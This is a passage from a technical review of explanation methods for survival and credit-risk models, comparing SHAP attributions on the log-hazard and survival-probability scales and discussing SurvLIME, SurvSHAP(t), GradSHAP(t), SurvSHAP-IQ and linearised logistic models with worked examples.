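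Clinical papers can leave the scale of their SHAP values unclear. *Exploratory Development and Interpretation of an Internally Validated XGBoost-Cox Model*, a study of rectal cancer, describes SHAP values as contributions to a "mortality risk score", which could mean a log-hazard, a hazard ratio or a probability of death. *Who can benefit from postmastectomy radiotherapy* does specify that its neural network outputs the log-hazard.

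### SurvLIME

SurvLIME explains a prediction by the coefficients of a local Cox model, so it works even for random survival forests, which have no additive scale of their own. As Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov describe in *SurvLIME* (2020), the method has five steps:

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard H0 from the training data.
2. Generate artificial patients close to the real one (1,000 in the experiments).
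3. Compute the model's cumulative hazard for each of them.
4. Give more weight to artificial patients who are closer to the real one.
5. Find the coefficients b that minimise

Σk wk Σj vkj² [log Hj(xk) − log H0j − b·xk]² (tj+1 − tj).

Here k runs over the artificial patients, with weights wk, and j runs over the intervals between event times. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the log cumulative hazards of the model and the Cox approximation. If hazards are proportional, coefficients on this scale are the same as on the log-hazard scale. The log cumulative hazard is also defined between the steps of a forest's predictions, where the log-hazard is not.

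Kovalev and colleagues chose the logarithm because it makes the minimisation problem convex, and so easy to solve, rather than for its meaning. They acknowledge that a difference between logarithms is not a difference between cumulative hazards, and they add the factor v = H/log H to compensate. They do not discuss that v² grows without limit as H approaches 1, where log H is zero. v² is about 0.002 at H = 0.1 and 73 at H = 0.9, so the fit depends mostly on times when predicted survival is near 37%. This makes no difference for a true Cox model, because the same coefficients fit at every time. For other models, the explanation may describe one part of the follow-up much better than the rest.

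In tests on simulated data, SurvLIME recovered a Cox model's coefficients well. When a single Cox model was fitted to two groups with different true coefficients, the explanations were closer to the fitted model's coefficients (errors of 0.023 and 0.014 for patients from the two groups) than to the true ones (0.089 and 0.065), as they should be for a method that explains models. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues object that all the simulated data came from Cox models, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method explains other models. *SurvBeX* (2023), which replaces the Cox approximation with a more flexible one, warns that hazards may not be proportional even among very similar patients.

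The baseline is another weak point because the formula has no free intercept, so an error in H0 passes into the coefficients. Kovalev and colleagues estimate H0 with the Nelson–Aalen method, which ignores the features, whereas a Cox model's baseline describes a person whose features are all zero. According to the 2024 review, the available software instead uses the Breslow estimator, the usual choice for a Cox model.

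### Exponentiated attributions

Few readers think in log-hazards, so it is tempting to exponentiate the attributions. This turns their sum into a product. For the patient with both features in the running example, where A doubles the hazard and B triples it, the base value becomes 2.45 and the attributions become 1.41 for A and 1.73 for B. Their product is the patient's hazard:

2.45 × 1.41 × 1.73 = 6.

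The average hazard in this population is 3, but the base value on the log-hazard scale corresponds to a hazard of 2.45. The base value is an average of logarithms, so its exponential is the geometric mean, here the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 3 × 6. The geometric mean is below the ordinary average whenever hazards vary. The two factors also multiply to 2.45, which is the patient's hazard relative to the geometric mean. Their hazard is only twice the ordinary average, so it would be wrong to tell them that it is 2.45 times the average.

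An exponentiated attribution is not a hazard ratio either, because it compares the patient with the population average, not with someone who lacks the feature. If a share p of the population has the feature, the exponentiated attribution for someone who has it is the hazard ratio raised to the power 1 − p. The table shows the invented patient with the mutation and a late-stage tumour.

| Feature | Share who have it | Hazard ratio | Log-hazard attribution | Exponentiated attribution |
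|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| B | 50% | 3 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Mutation | 10% | 2 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| Late stage | 50% | 4 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

A and the mutation have the same hazard ratio but different factors, because the mutation is rarer. Late stage has twice the mutation's hazard ratio but nearly the same factor.

### Why the factors do not convert into changes in survival

The change in survival that we attribute to A's factor depends on whether we have already applied B's. If we start from the survival probability at the geometric mean hazard and apply A's factor to the cumulative hazard, survival falls by a different amount than if we apply B's factor first and then A's.

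| Baseline cumulative hazard | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at the geometric mean hazard | 0.783 | 0.086 |
| Average survival | 0.753 | 0.139 |
| Fall from A's factor, applied first | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Fall from A's factor, applied second | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Fall from B's factor, applied first | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Fall from B's factor, applied second | 0.158 | 0.029 |
| Fall from both factors | 0.234 | 0.084 |

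Converting each factor separately, as if it came first, gives a total fall in survival of 0.204 at the earlier time, which is too small, and 0.127 at the later time, which is too large. The starting point is also wrong, because survival at the geometric mean hazard differs from average survival.

Another option is to rescale the log-hazard attributions so that they add up to the patient's survival minus the average. But this gives A and B the same relative importance at all times, which the Shapley values for survival do not. It also fails for a patient whose log-hazard attributions sum to zero. At the earlier time, that patient's survival would be 0.783, which is 0.030 above average, but the rescaled attributions would still sum to zero.

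### Hazard ratios from attributions

In a Cox model without interactions, an analyst can recover the hazard ratio for any yes/no feature from its log-hazard attributions. The analyst exponentiates each person's attribution, averages the results separately among people with and without the feature, and divides the first average by the second. For A, this gives 1.41/0.71 = 2, the correct hazard ratio.

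Calculating a hazard ratio from average exponentiated attributions can give a badly wrong answer when features interact. Suppose that a treatment doubles the hazard in women and halves it in men, that half the population are women, and that half of each sex receive the treatment. The Shapley value assigns half of this interaction to sex, so the treatment's exponentiated attribution is 1.19 for treated women and untreated men, and 0.84 for untreated women and treated men. The averages with and without treatment are equal, so the calculated hazard ratio is 1. Among women alone, the calculated ratio is 1.19/0.84 = 1.41, but the true ratio is 2.

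Published studies often report attributions alongside hazard ratios from a separate analysis. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* compares averaged SHAP values from Delphi-2M, a model of people's disease histories, with hazard estimates from a Cox model. If the attributions are on the log-hazard scale, the comparison is reasonable for rare diseases. When 1% of people have a disease with a hazard ratio of 2, the exponentiated attribution for having it is 1.99. *Leveraging machine learning with real-world data for hypothesis generation*, a study of Parkinson's disease among farmers, warns that SHAP values are neither causal effects nor epidemiological effect sizes. It takes its hazard ratios from separate Cox models, each with one feature plus age and sex. Those ratios can differ from the attributions even on the same scale, because the boosted-tree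 model uses many more features.

### Large effects on small risks

Critics of the log-hazard scale object that a large effect on it may hardly change survival. A hazard ratio of 10 has a log-hazard effect of 2.30, but with a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.001 it lowers survival only from 99.9% to 99.0%. A hazard ratio of 1.5 has an effect of only 0.41, but with a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.5 it lowers survival from 60.7% to 47.2%. Ranking the two by log-hazard effect would therefore put the smaller change in survival first.

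A defender can answer that this comparison involves two different baselines. For one patient at one time, the disagreement about order disappears if one removes each feature separately and leaves the others unchanged. Of two features that both raise the log-hazard, the one with the larger effect also lowers survival more, because survival always falls as the log-hazard rises. In the running example, at a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.1, removing A would raise survival from 0.549 to 0.741, and removing B would raise it to 0.819. Shapley values can rank two such features differently on different scales because they average over other people's feature values.

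A reader can also calculate how a single change affects survival from the hazard ratio and the patient's own survival probability, without an attribution for survival. In this example, removing a feature that doubles the hazard raises the survival probability to the power ½, which changes it from 0.549 to 0.741.

Small differences near 0 or 1 can also matter in themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that the best bet on an event with a probability of 1% is very different from the best bet at 0.00001%, while the best bets at 50% and 51% are almost the same. In survival analysis, small differences can also grow over time. Once the baseline cumulative hazard reaches 0.1, the hazard ratio of 10 lowers survival from 90.5% to 36.8%, although its effect on the log-hazard stays at 2.30 throughout.

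These replies depend on the reader also knowing the survival probability. A patient told only that a feature contributes 2.30 to the log-hazard cannot tell whether it lowers their survival probability by one percentage point or fifty-four.

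## The case for explaining the survival probability itself

People who use a prediction usually act on a probability. A patient weighs the chance of being alive in five years with and without an operation, and a lender sets an interest rate based on the chance of default. Advocates of explaining the survival probability argue that attributions should be in the same units as the number the decision depends on. Even Langbein and colleagues, whose theorems show how the transformation creates interactions, call hazard and survival functions "natural, interpretable targets" in their 2026 paper.

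### Decisions depend on absolute risk

Suppose a drug halves the hazard at all times. Halving the hazard takes the square root of the survival probability, so the drug raises one patient's five-year survival probability from 95% to 97.5% and another's from 50% to 70.7%. A doctor would have to treat about 40 patients like the first to have one more survivor after five years, but only about five like the second. If the drug seriously harms one in 20 of the people who take it, this difference may decide who should get it. The drug's effect on the log-hazard is −0.69 for both patients, so it does not help the doctor choose between them. Nguyen and Guilloux list choosing treatments, sorting patients into groups and scheduling follow-up visits among the clinical decisions that rely on predicted risk.

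Attributions for the survival probability also add up to a number that users can see, whereas most users never see the log-hazard. If the average five-year survival probability is 70% and a patient's is 45%, the attributions account for the 25-percentage-point difference. In lending, US law requires lenders to give up to four reasons for a negative credit decision, as Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking Log Odds*. The applicant's probability of default led to the refusal, so an advocate of explaining probabilities would look for the reasons on that scale.

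Every survival model also predicts a survival curve, while some, such as random survival forests, have no usable log-hazard. An analyst can therefore compare a forest with a Cox model for the same patient on the survival scale.

### How SurvSHAP(t) works

SurvSHAP(t), the method of Krzyziński and colleagues, produces one attribution curve per feature in four steps:

1. Choose the times to explain, usually the times at which events occurred in the training data.
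2. For each set D of features and each time t, calculate the value function, here the expected survival probability E[S(t|X) | XD = xD].
3. Calculate each feature's Shapley value at t from these expected survival probabilities.
4. Connect each feature's attributions across the chosen times to form a curve.

The third step is expensive, since eight features can already be added in 40,320 orders. Krzyziński and colleagues therefore either sample some of the orders or use a weighted linear regression. The regression treats each set of features as one observation, with the value function as the outcome. With p features, a set of s features gets the weight

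(p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)],

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. With eight features, a set of one or seven counts 20 times as much as a set of four. The weights do not depend on time, so a single regression with many outcomes gives the whole curves.

Krzyziński and colleagues rank features by the area between each feature's curve and zero, ignoring signs. In the running example, where A doubles the hazard and B triples it, each area is the expected years of life lost to that feature, relative to the average. With a baseline hazard of 0.05 a year, a patient with both features can expect to live 3.3 of the next 20 years, compared with an average of 7.7. The areas are 1.6 years for A and 2.8 years for B, which add up to the difference of 4.4 years. They add up because neither curve crosses zero. If one did, its area would add years gained to years lost, and the total would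 no longer match the difference.

The ranking number also depends on the length of follow-up. B's area is 1.45 times A's over two years and 1.71 times over 20 years.

Another option is to divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the attributions at that time. Krzyziński and colleagues observe that these shares were constant over time in a Cox model. They are not exactly constant in general, since A's share in the running example is 40% after 2 years, 34% after 20 years and 40% again after 40 years.

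In *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare*, Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues (2023) summarise attributions for a whole population by averaging their sizes over patients at each time. In one application, they predict how long 1,235 patients in Warsaw would stay in hospital after a chest X-ray, so the event is discharge and "survival" means still being in hospital. Using time-dependent explanations, they found that a model had a harmful bias towards medical devices visible in the images.

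### Tests of SurvSHAP(t)

Krzyziński and colleagues first tested whether SurvSHAP(t) could reveal a time-dependent effect. They simulated 1,000 people with five features, one of which lowered the hazard at first and raised it later. They then fitted a random survival forest and a Cox model to the data. The table shows the share of people for whom a feature's attribution changed sign, counting a change only if the attribution spent at least 5% of the period examined on each side of zero.

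| Feature | Random survival forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent effect, yes/no feature | 0.954 | 0.000 |
| Constant effect, yes/no feature | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Constant effect, numerical feature | 0.154 | 0.072 |
| Constant effect, numerical feature | 0.274 | 0.066 |
| Practically no effect, numerical feature | 0.481 | 0.015 |

SurvSHAP(t) clearly identifies the time-dependent feature in the forest, and it shows that the Cox model did not capture the time-dependent effect. But the feature with practically no effect has the second-highest share in the forest, presumably because attributions close to zero change sign easily. The attributions of the numerical features also change sign for some people in the Cox model, although its hazard ratios are constant. As shown earlier, this can happen to people with values near the average. It cannot happen with a yes/no feature in a Cox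 model, because the only alternative to the person's own value is always better or always worse.

They then compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, which explains a prediction using the coefficients of a local Cox model. They simulated two datasets of 1,000 people, with five features drawn from the surface of a sphere centred on zero in the first dataset and away from zero in the second. Only two features in each dataset had a noticeable effect on the hazard. For each person in a test set, they ranked the features by the size of xj × bj in a fitted Cox model and treated this as the true ranking. The scores are average rank correlations with the true ranking, giving most weight to the top places, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

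| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Centred away from zero | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t) scored higher than SurvLIME on both datasets, but this is not evidence for the survival scale. The "true" ranking is based on effects on the log-hazard, the scale that SurvLIME explains. If SurvLIME had recovered the Cox coefficients exactly, it would have scored 1, so its lower scores reflect poor estimates of the coefficients. In the first dataset, where the average of every feature is about zero, exact Shapley values for the log-hazard would also have scored close to 1, better than SurvSHAP(t).

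In the second dataset, the benchmark is not quite fair to Shapley values on either scale, because it measures a feature's distance from zero, while Shapley values measure its distance from the average. One of the influential features has an average of −8 and a coefficient of −0.15. For a person at that average, the benchmark gives the feature an importance of about 1.2, but its Shapley value for the log-hazard is zero. This may explain part of the fall from 0.917 to 0.745.

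Random survival forests have no true coefficients, so Krzyziński and colleagues measured how much shuffling each feature worsened the integrated Brier score. This benchmark favours the survival scale because the score is based on the squared difference between predicted survival probabilities and what happened. In the first dataset, SurvLIME's rankings were close to random by this standard, and SurvSHAP(t)'s were much more consistent. On records of 299 heart-failure patients in Pakistan, SurvSHAP(t) ranked either ejection fraction or serum creatinine, the forest's two most important features, first in 260 predictions. These results suggest that SurvSHAP(t) is the more dependable method, but comparing the scales themselves would require Shapley values for both outputs of the same model.

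### GradSHAP(t)

SurvSHAP(t) becomes slow when a model has many features. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) introduced GradSHAP(t), a faster alternative for neural networks. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients.

The method draws a reference patient x̃ from the data and moves in a straight line from that patient's features to those of the patient of interest, x. At each point on the line, it calculates the gradient of the survival probability with respect to each feature. The attribution of feature j is the average gradient along the line times the difference between the two patients in that feature, averaged over many reference patients:

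φj(t) = average over x̃ of (xj − x̃j) × ∫ ∂S(t | x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xj dα, with α from 0 to 1.

For each reference patient, these products add up to the difference between the two survival probabilities, because adding up small changes along a path gives the total change. After averaging over the reference patients, the attributions add up to the patient's survival probability minus the reference patients' average, as with SurvSHAP(t). The software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, so this equality is only approximate.

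Langbein and colleagues compared GradSHAP(t) with SurvSHAP(t) on simulated data, using three kinds of survival network. GradSHAP(t) was faster in every setting, and its advantage grew with the number of features. The sums were accurate with five points per line, and using 25 or 50 made them more accurate but took longer. In a test with five features of increasing importance and 300 people, the two methods ranked the features almost identically. Both rankings matched the simulated effects apart from some confusion over third place, while SurvLIME's rankings were less distinct.

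However, GradSHAP(t) does not always converge to the Shapley value. In a Cox model, each feature's gradient is its coefficient times a factor common to all features. With one reference patient, the method therefore divides the difference in survival in proportion to the features' contributions to the difference in log-hazard. Averaging over reference patients changes these proportions but does not produce Shapley values. In the running example, the two methods nearly agree after two and 20 years, but after 40 years, B is 1.5 times as important as A by the Shapley value and 1.85 times by GradSHAP(t). Both sets of attributions have the same total, so checking the sums cannot reveal this difference.

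Langbein and colleagues also applied GradSHAP(t) to a network that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from microscope images and four other features. For one 43-year-old man, the network predicted a higher survival probability than average in the first months and a lower one later. A favourable mutation raised his predicted survival probability throughout, though by less over time, and the image lowered it. The network extends DeepHit and predicts the distribution of survival times directly, so it has no built-in log-hazard to use in explaining this reversal.

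### Alice and Bob

The most direct evidence that people struggle with the additive scale comes from logistic models. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué et al., 2024) opens with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks of some bad outcome are 10% and 25%. The model classes anyone with a risk of at least 50% as high-risk. Both want to know what would happen if one of their features increased by one unit, and both learn that its coefficient is 1.61 (ln 5).

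To use this number, they first have to exponentiate it, which shows that their odds would become five times as large. Alice's odds would rise from 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 to 0.556, a risk of 0.556/1.556 = 35.7%. Bob's odds would rise from 0.333 to 1.667, a risk of 62.5%. Alice would remain low-risk and Bob would become high-risk, although both received the same explanation. If the bad outcome is default on a loan of $10,000 with nothing recovered, the lender's expected loss would increase by $2,570 for Alice and $3,750 for Bob.

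### A study of 36 practitioners

Dervovic and colleagues then tested whether skilled people can make such predictions. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

Each participant saw six scenarios. Each scenario showed the coefficients of two models with two features each, an input, both models' outputs for that input, and a changed value for one feature. One model was logistic and the other was a linear approximation to it, described below. The participants did not know what kinds of model these were or that they were related. For each model, they said whether the output would rise or fall, then chose the approximate size of the change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know". At the end they said which model was easier to use.

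| Task | Result | Difference in share correct, linear minus logistic (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Slightly more correct answers for the linear model | 3 to 16 percentage points | 0.0024 |
| Size of change | Mostly correct for the linear model; mostly "don't know" for the logistic model, then wrong answers | 23 to 50 percentage points | 0.000003 |
| Preference | 13 preferred the linear model, one the logistic model, and the largest group neither | – | 0.0009 |

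The small difference in the first task is unsurprising, since the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models. The large difference in the second task supports the view that few people can convert effects on the log-odds into changes in probability without help. It also weakens one defence of explaining the log-hazard, that readers can work out changes in survival for themselves.

The study is large enough to establish a difference among its participants, who were volunteers from one company, but the wide interval leaves the size of that difference uncertain. Patients and loan applicants would probably find the logistic model at least as hard, although nobody tested them. The participants also had to guess the shape of the logistic curve from examples. Someone who knew the model was logistic could have calculated the answer, as in the case of Alice and Bob, so the study does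 not show how well people would do with the formula or a calculator.

A more important limitation is that the study compares two models, not two explanations of the same model, and its participants did not see Shapley values on any scale. Shapley values for the logistic probability would not have answered the question about the size of the change either. In the running example, A's Shapley value for two-year survival is −0.083, but removing A would raise the patient's survival probability by 0.192. The linear model is easy to use because its effects are the same for everyone, and explaining a logistic model in probabilities does not make its effects uniform.

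Predicting a model's output correctly is also different from making good decisions with it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a score that adds up points or as a set of logical rules. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the points were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

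### Replacing the curve with a clipped line

The remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose is to change the model so that its effects add up in probability. They call the result a linearised additive model. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. If s is the log-odds, the new prediction is

½ + s/(2 × 2.5996), cut off at 0 and 1.

Dividing each coefficient by 5.2 then gives the change in probability per unit of the feature, without retraining the model. The constant 2.5996 minimises the squared difference between the line and the logistic curve over all possible log-odds. It is the same for every model because the calculation weights all log-odds values equally, regardless of how many people have each one.

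Alice and Bob's coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit raises the risk of either by 31 percentage points. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 41% and 56%. Strictly, the linearised model also changes the starting points:

| Model | Alice, before | Alice, after | Bob, before | Bob, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10.0% | 35.7% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Linearised | 7.7% | 38.7% | 28.9% | 59.8% |

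Alice still stays below 50% and Bob still crosses it. The two models differ by at most about seven percentage points, and the largest differences occur where the line reaches 0 and 1.

Dervovic and colleagues compared logistic and linearised models on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets to measure how much performance is lost by linearising. They measured ranking accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaults than to a random person who does not. The typical loss of AUC was 0.000 for plain logistic regression and 0.003 for two more flexible logistic models. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, also worsened slightly. The average error rose by about 0.005 and the largest by about 0.03. These increases were statistically significant for the flexible models but not for plain logistic regression.

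Clipping the line lowers the AUC only slightly because it can create ties between people at exactly 0 or exactly 1 but cannot reverse the order of two people. The results by dataset in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* fit this explanation. In the simpler of the two flexible models, clipping gave 78% of people in the Australian data a prediction of 0 or 1, and the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.878. In a set of home-equity loans, clipping affected 5% of people and the AUC did not change.

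The typical figures may understate the drop in performance, because 13 of the 24 datasets come from one company, Lending Club. Their features include the money recovered after a default, which nobody knows when a loan is granted. With this information, the flexible models had AUCs of at least 0.98, so even crude versions of them could rank borrowers well.

Clipping does more harm where small risks matter, because it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above 93% into 1. A screening programme that has to distinguish a 1% risk of cancer from a 5% risk could not use such a model. Dervovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a less steep line as one way to reduce it, though this makes the approximation worse elsewhere.

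### Dependence on other features and on time

The main objection to explaining probabilities is that a feature's attribution depends on the patient's other features and, for survival, on the chosen time. This objection applies to survival attributions for a Cox model but not to linearised models. Krzyziński and colleagues themselves warn that SurvSHAP(t) can mislead if the model is not additive.

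Advocates can reply that the patient's absolute risk also depends on the other features and the time. Suppose a treatment given at the start removes feature A entirely. For the running example, the table shows how many percentage points the treatment would add to the survival probability, next to A's attributions.

| Patient | Gain at 2 years | Gain at 20 years | Survival attribution of A, 2 years | Survival attribution of A, 20 years | Log-hazard attribution of A |
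|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19.2 | 4.7 | −0.083 | −0.047 | 0.35 |
| A only | 8.6 | 23.3 | −0.056 | −0.093 | 0.35 |

The patient with both features gains more from treatment if the aim is to survive the next two years, but the patient with only A gains more if the aim is to be alive in 20 years. The survival attributions reflect this reversal, while the log-hazard attribution is the same in all four cases. The survival attributions would therefore help a doctor with only one course of the treatment decide which patient should get it.

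The reply does not cover dependence on the reference population, which affects a patient's survival attributions but not their survival probability. If only 10% of the population had feature B instead of half, the predictions for the patient with both features would be the same at every time, but A's attribution at 20 years would change from −0.047 to −0.065. On the log-hazard scale, A's attribution depends on how common A is, but not on how common B is. The attributions also do not estimate the treatment's benefit. For the patient with both features, A's attribution at 20 years is the same size as the gain in survival probability from removing A, but at two years it is less than half the gain.

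The decision at hand often determines the time at which to explain the survival probability. A lender cares about the term of the loan, and a patient may care about surviving until a child grows up. When no single time matters most, Nguyen and Guilloux explain the expected survival time up to a fixed horizon, although someone still has to choose the horizon.

The attribution also depends on the time from which survival is measured. For patients already under observation, Nguyen and Guilloux define the survival probability as the chance of reaching a later date given survival so far. If a patient with only A is still alive after 20 years and the baseline hazard is constant, removing A then would raise the probability of surviving the next two years from 81.9% to 90.5%. This is the same 8.6-point gain as over the first two years when A is removed at the start. The 23.3-point gain at 20 years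 applies only to treatment given at the start. A doctor who sees the patient in year 20 therefore needs a new attribution for the next two years rather than a later point on the original curve.

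## Reporting interactions, or finding a scale on which effects add

An additive attribution has to divide every interaction among the features involved. Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid this. One keeps the output that users see and reports the interactions separately. The other searches for a scale on which the features hardly interact.

### SurvSHAP-IQ

The paper that introduced SurvFD in February 2026 also introduced SurvSHAP-IQ, a method for estimating interactions at each time. Like the Shapley value, it uses the value function v, the expected prediction when only some features are known. For features i and j and a set M of other known features, Langbein and colleagues define the discrete derivative

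Δij(M) = v(M ∪ {i, j}) − v(M ∪ {i}) − v(M ∪ {j}) + v(M).

The discrete derivative is the part of the joint effect of i and j that their separate effects don't account for, given that the features in M are already known. If M is empty, it equals the pure interaction from the functional decomposition. The interaction value φij is a weighted average of the discrete derivative over all sets M that exclude i and j. With p features, the weight of M is 1/[(p − 1) × C(p − 2, |M|)], so each size of M has the same total weight.

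The second-order decomposition at time t is then

F(t|x) = φ∅(t) + Σ φi(t|x) + Σ φij(t|x),

where F can be the log-hazard, the hazard or the survival probability. Each individual effect φi is the feature's ordinary Shapley value minus half of every interaction value that involves the feature. The terms add up to the prediction at every time, so local accuracy holds. It holds by construction, which makes it a check on the arithmetic but not on how the method divides the credit. In the simulations on known risk scores, the average error was at most about 0.2% of the size of the output for the true survival functions and 1.4% for fitted models.

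The running example, where A doubles the hazard and B triples it, has only two features, so M can only be empty. The interaction value is therefore the pure interaction, and the individual effects are the pure effects. For the patient with both features, the decomposition of the hazard, in units of the baseline hazard, is

6 = 3 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5.

For a patient with only A, the decomposition is 2 = 3 + 1 − 1.5 − 0.5. A has an individual effect of 1 in both patients, but its Shapley value is 0.75 in this patient and 1.25 in the other. Reporting the interaction separately therefore makes A's effects comparable between patients without leaving the hazard scale.

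With more than two features, the decomposition also has to allocate interactions among three or more of them. If a third independent feature, C, multiplies the hazard by five and half the population has it, the average hazard becomes 9, and a patient with all three features has a hazard of 30.

| Term | Pure effect | Second-order decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 9 | 9 |
| A | 3 | 2.83 |
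| B | 4.5 | 4.33 |
| C | 6 | 5.83 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 3 | 3.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | – |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Each of the three pairs receives half of the three-way interaction. Together they receive 1.5 times the interaction, so each individual effect loses a sixth of the interaction to correct the total. The individual effects are therefore close to the pure effects here, but no longer equal to them.

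### The cost of the calculation

The exact method evaluates v for every subset of features at every time, and p features have 2^p subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 70 have about 10²¹. Each evaluation averages many predictions. Extra time points add less work than extra features, because most survival models predict a whole curve at once and the same predictions can be reused at every time.

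For larger models, SurvSHAP-IQ evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted regression, as SurvSHAP(t) does, but with an extra term for each pair of features. The number of calculations then grows with a power of p instead of doubling with every feature. Langbein and colleagues compared this approximation with three others on problems with 10 to 16 features, where they could still compute the exact values. The regression was the most accurate, but it was unstable when they sampled only 64 sets for ten features, barely enough to estimate ten individual effects and 45 interactions. *PolySHAP*, by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, also adds interaction terms to such a regression, but to estimate ordinary Shapley values.

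### Results for patients

The uveal melanoma model discussed earlier, in which tumour diameter and cell division interact, has 100 trees and was trained on nine features from 150 patients. Its C-index was 0.927 on those patients and 0.758 on the 77 validation patients. The drop suggests that the model also learned patterns specific to the training data, which may include some of the interactions. SurvSHAP-IQ describes the interactions in a model, whether or not they exist in the disease. For the validation patients, Langbein and colleagues found that age, tumour diameter and the rate of cell division mattered most for predicted survival, and that several pairs of features interacted strongly.

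They also trained a random survival forest on 1,151 people with HIV to predict the time to AIDS or death from four features. On the survival scale, they found a strong interaction between CD4 immune cell count and the Karnofsky score, which rates how well a patient copes with daily activities. They suggest that a Cox model might benefit from including this interaction. The survival plot is not evidence for this, because a Cox model with no product term would also show an interaction on the survival scale between two features with large effects. Fitting the Cox model with and without the product term would show whether the interaction helps.

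Langbein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a forest fitted to data from 144 breast cancer patients. It used 76 features, 70 of them measurements of gene activity. None of the 2,850 pairwise interactions was among the 76 most important terms, which they take as support for an additive Cox model. However, thousands of small interactions can add up to a large total. Also, if every feature has a small effect, pairwise interactions will tend to be small on both the survival and log-hazard scales, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The result is therefore weak evidence about which scale is additive.

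The neural network for breast cancer described earlier, which combines microscope images with clinical features, had a C-index of 0.74 on 148 test patients. To explain its predictions for one patient, Langbein and colleagues treated the six most influential image patches and the eight clinical features as 14 separate features, and evaluated all 16,384 subsets of these features. For survival at 4.24 years, they found a strong interaction between having no cancer in the lymph nodes and having had a lumpectomy, an operation that removes only part of the breast. Image patches interacted with one another but not with clinical features. This may be partly because the analysis replaced an unknown patch with another from the same patient, so it never compared the patient's tissue with anyone else's.

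Some of this patient's interactions differed between the survival probability and the event-time probability, which is the probability of dying in one particular interval. Langbein and colleagues suggest that this extends their result about induced interactions to models without multiplicative hazards. But in this network, the survival probability is one minus the sum of the event-time probabilities so far. That relation is linear, so it cannot induce interactions. A pair's interaction on the survival scale is minus the sum of its interactions on the event-time scale over all intervals up to that time. If two patches interact only in the first year, their interaction will still appear in the survival probability at 4.24 years, but not in the event-time probability for the interval at 4.24 years.

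### Separating induced interactions from learned ones

These cases show that an interaction on the output scale can come from the model, the transformation or both. To find out which, an analyst has to examine the additive scale too. This requires little extra work, because the analyst can take logarithms of the same predicted hazards before averaging them.

If the features interact on both scales, the analyst cannot subtract one interaction from the other, because they have different units. The analyst can instead remove the interactions from the log-hazard, convert the result to a hazard or survival probability, and decompose that. Any interactions that appear are induced by the conversion. For a random survival forest, the log cumulative hazard could replace the log-hazard, but this means choosing an additive scale for a model that has none of its own.

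### Whether people can read interactions

A second-order explanation has 45 curves for nine features (nine for individual effects and 36 for pairs) and 2,485 for 70 features. Langbein and colleagues did not go beyond pairs or about 70 features in their experiments, and they call visualising interactions an open challenge. They write in a plain-language summary that their tools help doctors understand what models have learned, but they report no test with doctors.

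Users have had trouble reading other interaction plots. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that adds features to a plot one at a time and shows the interaction as the gap between two curves. All five machine-learning experts who tried it struggled with the plot, although three eventually felt they understood it. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, only a few participants correctly read a heatmap of an interaction between two features. SurvSHAP-IQ draws different plots, and five experts are a small sample, but doctors would probably not find interactions easier to understand than machine-learning experts did.

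Reporting interactions of every order makes an explanation much longer. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, counted 751 non-zero terms for one prediction of bicycle rentals. For a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with high blood pressure and diabetes, the full explanation of the predicted survival probability had 2,516 terms. Age and high blood pressure together raised the probability by 7.8 percentage points, while the four-way interaction of age, high blood pressure, diabetes and race lowered it by 9.0 points.

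Xu and colleagues shorten the list by sorting features into groups. Their method looks for groups whose separate effects add up to nearly the whole prediction, and it penalises large groups. For a 55-year-old patient, it grouped age, high blood pressure and diabetes, with an interaction of +18.6 points. They interpret this to mean that the two diseases do less harm at 55 than at the higher ages typical of the dataset. The ordinary Shapley value of high blood pressure was +7.1 points, as if the disease had protected the patient. Grouping works less well when the transformation itself induces interactions. In a Cox model explained on the survival scale, all features with an effect interact, so any division into groups separates interacting features.

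*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes another compromise, which gives three numbers for each feature: its effect alone, its effect in the context of the other features, and an interaction effect. In the running example, A raises the expected hazard by 1 when it is the only known feature and by 1.5 when B is also known, a difference of 0.5. This keeps the list short but does not show which other features each feature interacts with.

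### Learning the scale from the data

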